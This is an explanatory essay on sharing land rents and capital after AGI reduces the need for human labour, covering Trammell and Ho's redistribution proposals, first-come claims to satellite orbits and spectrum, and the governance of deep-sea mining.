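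This kind of arrangement can keep any one owner from defecting and still collapse if all the owners defect together. Suppose ten robot owners each gain 20 a year from dealing with one another, and each pays 5 a year to support everyone else. If the others shut out anyone who stops paying, a defector saves 5 but loses 20, so all ten pay. But if all ten agree to stop paying and keep dealing with each other, each saves 5 and loses nothing. Trammell and Ho accept that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could upset an arrangement that relied on the owners' generosity, and they understand why people would want a stronger guarantee.

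Support for the elderly is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the elderly vote and most taxpayers expect to be old one day, whereas few robot owners would expect to end up without robots. The disabled and the destitute are better examples, since most taxpayers don't expect to join them, but many governments support them less generously.

Oil money doesn't always lead governments to neglect their citizens. Trammell and Ho mention Alaska's fund, which pays dividends to residents, and Norway's, which pays for public services. Both places had elected governments before they had much oil revenue. That is a reason to set up any sharing of land rent while people still have bargaining power.

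People might lose access to land even if they kept receiving money. In a much larger economy, the owners of robots could give everyone a comfortable income from a small share of their wealth, but giving every family a garden would take about as much land as it does now. A ruling group might therefore keep feeding and entertaining people it didn't need, but still move them off desirable land such as the coast.

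Neither side thinks the outcome is fixed. Drago and Laine want to protect the world against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of them strengthens the case for centralising power. They also want to put AI in ordinary people's hands and make institutions more democratic. Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), would give people AI agents to negotiate for them over matters such as noise and land use, under rules that a state enforces. This could give residents much more say in local decisions, but the pessimists doubt that the state would still enforce the rules for everyone.

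### From charity to kill switches

Trammell and Ho arrange proposals for sharing wealth by how much control they give people over the capital that produces it. Their scale doesn't treat land separately, but each step has a rough equivalent for land.

| Trammell and Ho's scale | Equivalent for land |
|---|---|
| Philanthropy: owners choose to give | Owners let people use their land as a favour |
| Universal basic income: the state pays everyone cash | The state taxes land and pays everyone, and people rent |
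| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns capital and distributes the returns | A public body owns the land, leases it and shares the rent |
| Universal basic capital: citizens own the assets | Each person owns a plot, or a voting share in a land trust |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches: citizens can also shut down equipment | Residents can also cut off something that land users need, such as water |

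Owning shares has an advantage over taxing companies, because shareholders receive their dividends wherever a company moves. This matters less for land, which can't leave the country. The main advantage of owning a plot is that a later government would find it harder to take away than a yearly payment. A government can stop a payment by changing one line of the budget, but to take back a million plots it has to change a million titles and remove the people who live there.

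Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution partly because working people, by then literate and living in cities, could organise and strike. If nobody needed their work, kill switches that let them stop some of the machines could take the place of strikes. They offer this as an extreme case to illustrate the principle, and warn that it would be immensely risky if done badly.

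Residents could not switch off land itself, but they could control its water gates, power lines or access roads. Their power would depend largely on how they divided that control. If 100 residents each controlled 1% of a chip plant's water, 30 who objected to its plans could cut its supply by 30%, much as in a strike. If each resident could cut off all the water, any one of them could demand nearly the whole profit, like the last owner to sell a plot needed for the robot factory. If 60 had to agree to cut the supply, a minority of 40 could not use it to protect themselves. In all three cases, a plant owner with enough armed robots could seize the water gate.

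People could also use cash payments to buy land. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a state might hand out control directly instead. People may save too little or invest badly, the state may be able to arrange control more cheaply, and widespread ownership may protect people other than the owners. The last reason applies well to homes. A government is less likely to try to evict half a town than three families, so each family that owns its home makes its neighbours a little safer. A family that sells to a billionaire reduces that safety, which is an argument for limiting resale even when the sale is good for the family.

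### First come, first served in orbit

No government has the authority to police an orbit as it would a harbour. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. It also makes each country responsible for authorising and supervising its own companies there. The treaty is less clear about materials that people remove. In 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens own what they mine from asteroids and the moon, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017.

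Satellites need radio frequencies, so the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates spectrum use, also does much of the coordination of orbits. It gives priority to whoever files first. New Space Economy's *Spectrum Scarcity and the Satellite Broadband Land Grab* criticises this rule for rewarding speed over readiness to operate.

China has filed plans for more than 200,000 satellites in about 14 constellations, according to Cheng and Ma (2026), in *Satellite industry set for rapid expansion*. Two would have 96,714 satellites each. PolicyTracker reports that the institute behind these two has no website, and that the applications went in one day before the institute was registered. Rwanda, which can't launch satellites itself, earlier filed for 337,320, and none has reached orbit. As with the speculative requests in America's electricity queues, a place near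 the front costs little and might become valuable.

The ITU uses deadlines to clear out such claims. An operator generally has seven years to bring its frequencies into use. According to Advanced Television, it must then launch 10% of its satellites within two more years, half within five and all of them within seven. An operator can therefore hold its place for nine years with less than a tenth of its satellites in orbit, which is a long time if AGI arrives during those years. Governments may revise the rules at a world radio conference in 2027. China in Space's *Chinese Constellation Operators Submit Plans for Almost 200,000 New Satellites* says Chinese writers have suggested that the huge filings were meant to start a debate about the first-come rule.

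The largest plan so far is for data centres in space. Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 the FCC, the American spectrum regulator, approved up to a million SpaceX satellites for this purpose. SpaceX also plans 42,000 satellites for its Starlink internet service. The FCC deferred part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital Compute* (2026). In a February notice, the FCC (2026) quoted SpaceX as calling the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use all of its sun's power.

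SpaceX must launch one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. If it just meets each deadline, it will need to launch about 365 satellites a day between 2035 and 2038, and about 685 a day from then until 2040. Meanwhile, it holds permission for far more satellites than it has in orbit.

Many of these satellites could use orbits that follow the line between day and night, where solar panels get continuous sunlight. Other companies want the same orbits. The Secure World Foundation, a space policy group, lists nine companies planning orbital data centres. Five are American and need the FCC's approval, which only SpaceX has received. The foundation had asked for a review covering the night sky and the effects of so many satellites burning up in the atmosphere. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction.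 The American Astronomical Society objected that no other licensing agency could consider them either.

The FCC auctions spectrum to phone companies, but a 2000 law forbids it from auctioning orbits or spectrum for international satellite services. SpaceX therefore doesn't pay a price that reflects what rivals, astronomers or other countries give up. An American auction would only partly correct this, because the United States would collect the rent on a resource that no country can own under the Outer Space Treaty.

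### The seabed and the state that stayed out

The seabed beyond national waters has a regulator with much more authority on paper. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the minerals there are the common heritage of humankind, so no state may claim them and countries must share the benefits fairly. This is close to Henry George's principle. The International Seabed Authority has more than 170 members and the power to "organize, regulate, and control" mining on everyone's behalf, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

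The Authority has been writing its rules for commercial mining since 2014. It will not finish in 2026, and negotiations resume in March 2027, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). By the end of July 2026, 46 countries wanted a moratorium or a pause. Members still disagree about how to share the benefits. One delegate feared that mining would earn the Authority "little money", and some of that might have to go to compensating countries that mine the same metals on land.

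The Authority could also be open to capture. Its council reserves seats for the countries that consume, export or have invested most in the minerals. The Authority is also meant to have its own mining company, the Enterprise, so it would regulate miners and compete with them. In July, members and observers complained that the council had approved several decisions discussed only in closed meetings.

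The most serious challenge so far has come from the United States, which never joined the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed permits, including for international waters, under a 1980 American law. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, already held exploration contracts from the Authority through subsidiaries. Its American subsidiary applied to the US government for many of the same areas.

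A company that dislikes a government's rules on land usually has to find another site, but The Metals Company could keep its site at sea and apply to another government. The International Seabed Authority opened an inquiry, and two of the company's subsidiaries challenged it before an international tribunal. In July 2026 the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the subsidiaries' right to a fair process. That same month, the Authority's council extended one of their contracts for five years after finding that the subsidiary met the criteria for renewal.

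Supporters of American licensing see it as a matter of security. A memo from the House Committee on Natural Resources (2026) warns that China could use its hold on minerals to coerce other countries, and says China has more seabed exploration licences than anyone else. The United States told the Authority's members in July that the applications met its legal requirements but that it hadn't yet approved any.

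No commercial mining had permission from either side by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but the American process has since moved quickly. Officials had certified The Metals Company's exploration application by late September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) reports that campaigners challenged the certification in court because the government hadn't published the supporting documents. In October, The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026) reported that the areas claimed under American law were nearly as large as those the Authority had licensed. The Metals Company expects a decision on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals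 Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

The United States has also begun leasing the seabed in its own waters, where its authority is much clearer. In November it held its first auction, off American Samoa. A company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres (Tomassoni 2026, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*), or about 19 cents an acre. The low price may reflect the risks of an untested industry, but an auction is also a poor measure of a resource's value if few companies are ready to bid.

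Officials held the auction even though a federal judge had already found that they broke wildlife law, according to Euronews' *US auctions first ever deep-sea mining leases, ignoring court ruling* (2026). By the end of the month, the court had halted the Pacific mining plans because regulators hadn't assessed the risks to endangered animals, as Common Dreams' *After First Deep-Sea Mining Auction, Court Affirms 'Reckless' Trump Plan Violates US* (2026) reports. An American court can give orders to American officials, but the Seabed Authority has no comparable power over a government that never joined it.

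The Authority's members could still make unauthorised mining less profitable. Campaigners want them to stop their citizens and companies from taking part, and have suggested a blacklist of firms that mine without the Authority's permission. In July the members couldn't agree even to ask the tribunal for an opinion on the legal consequences of such mining. They did elect Italy to the council on the understanding that it would give up its seat if the United States joined.
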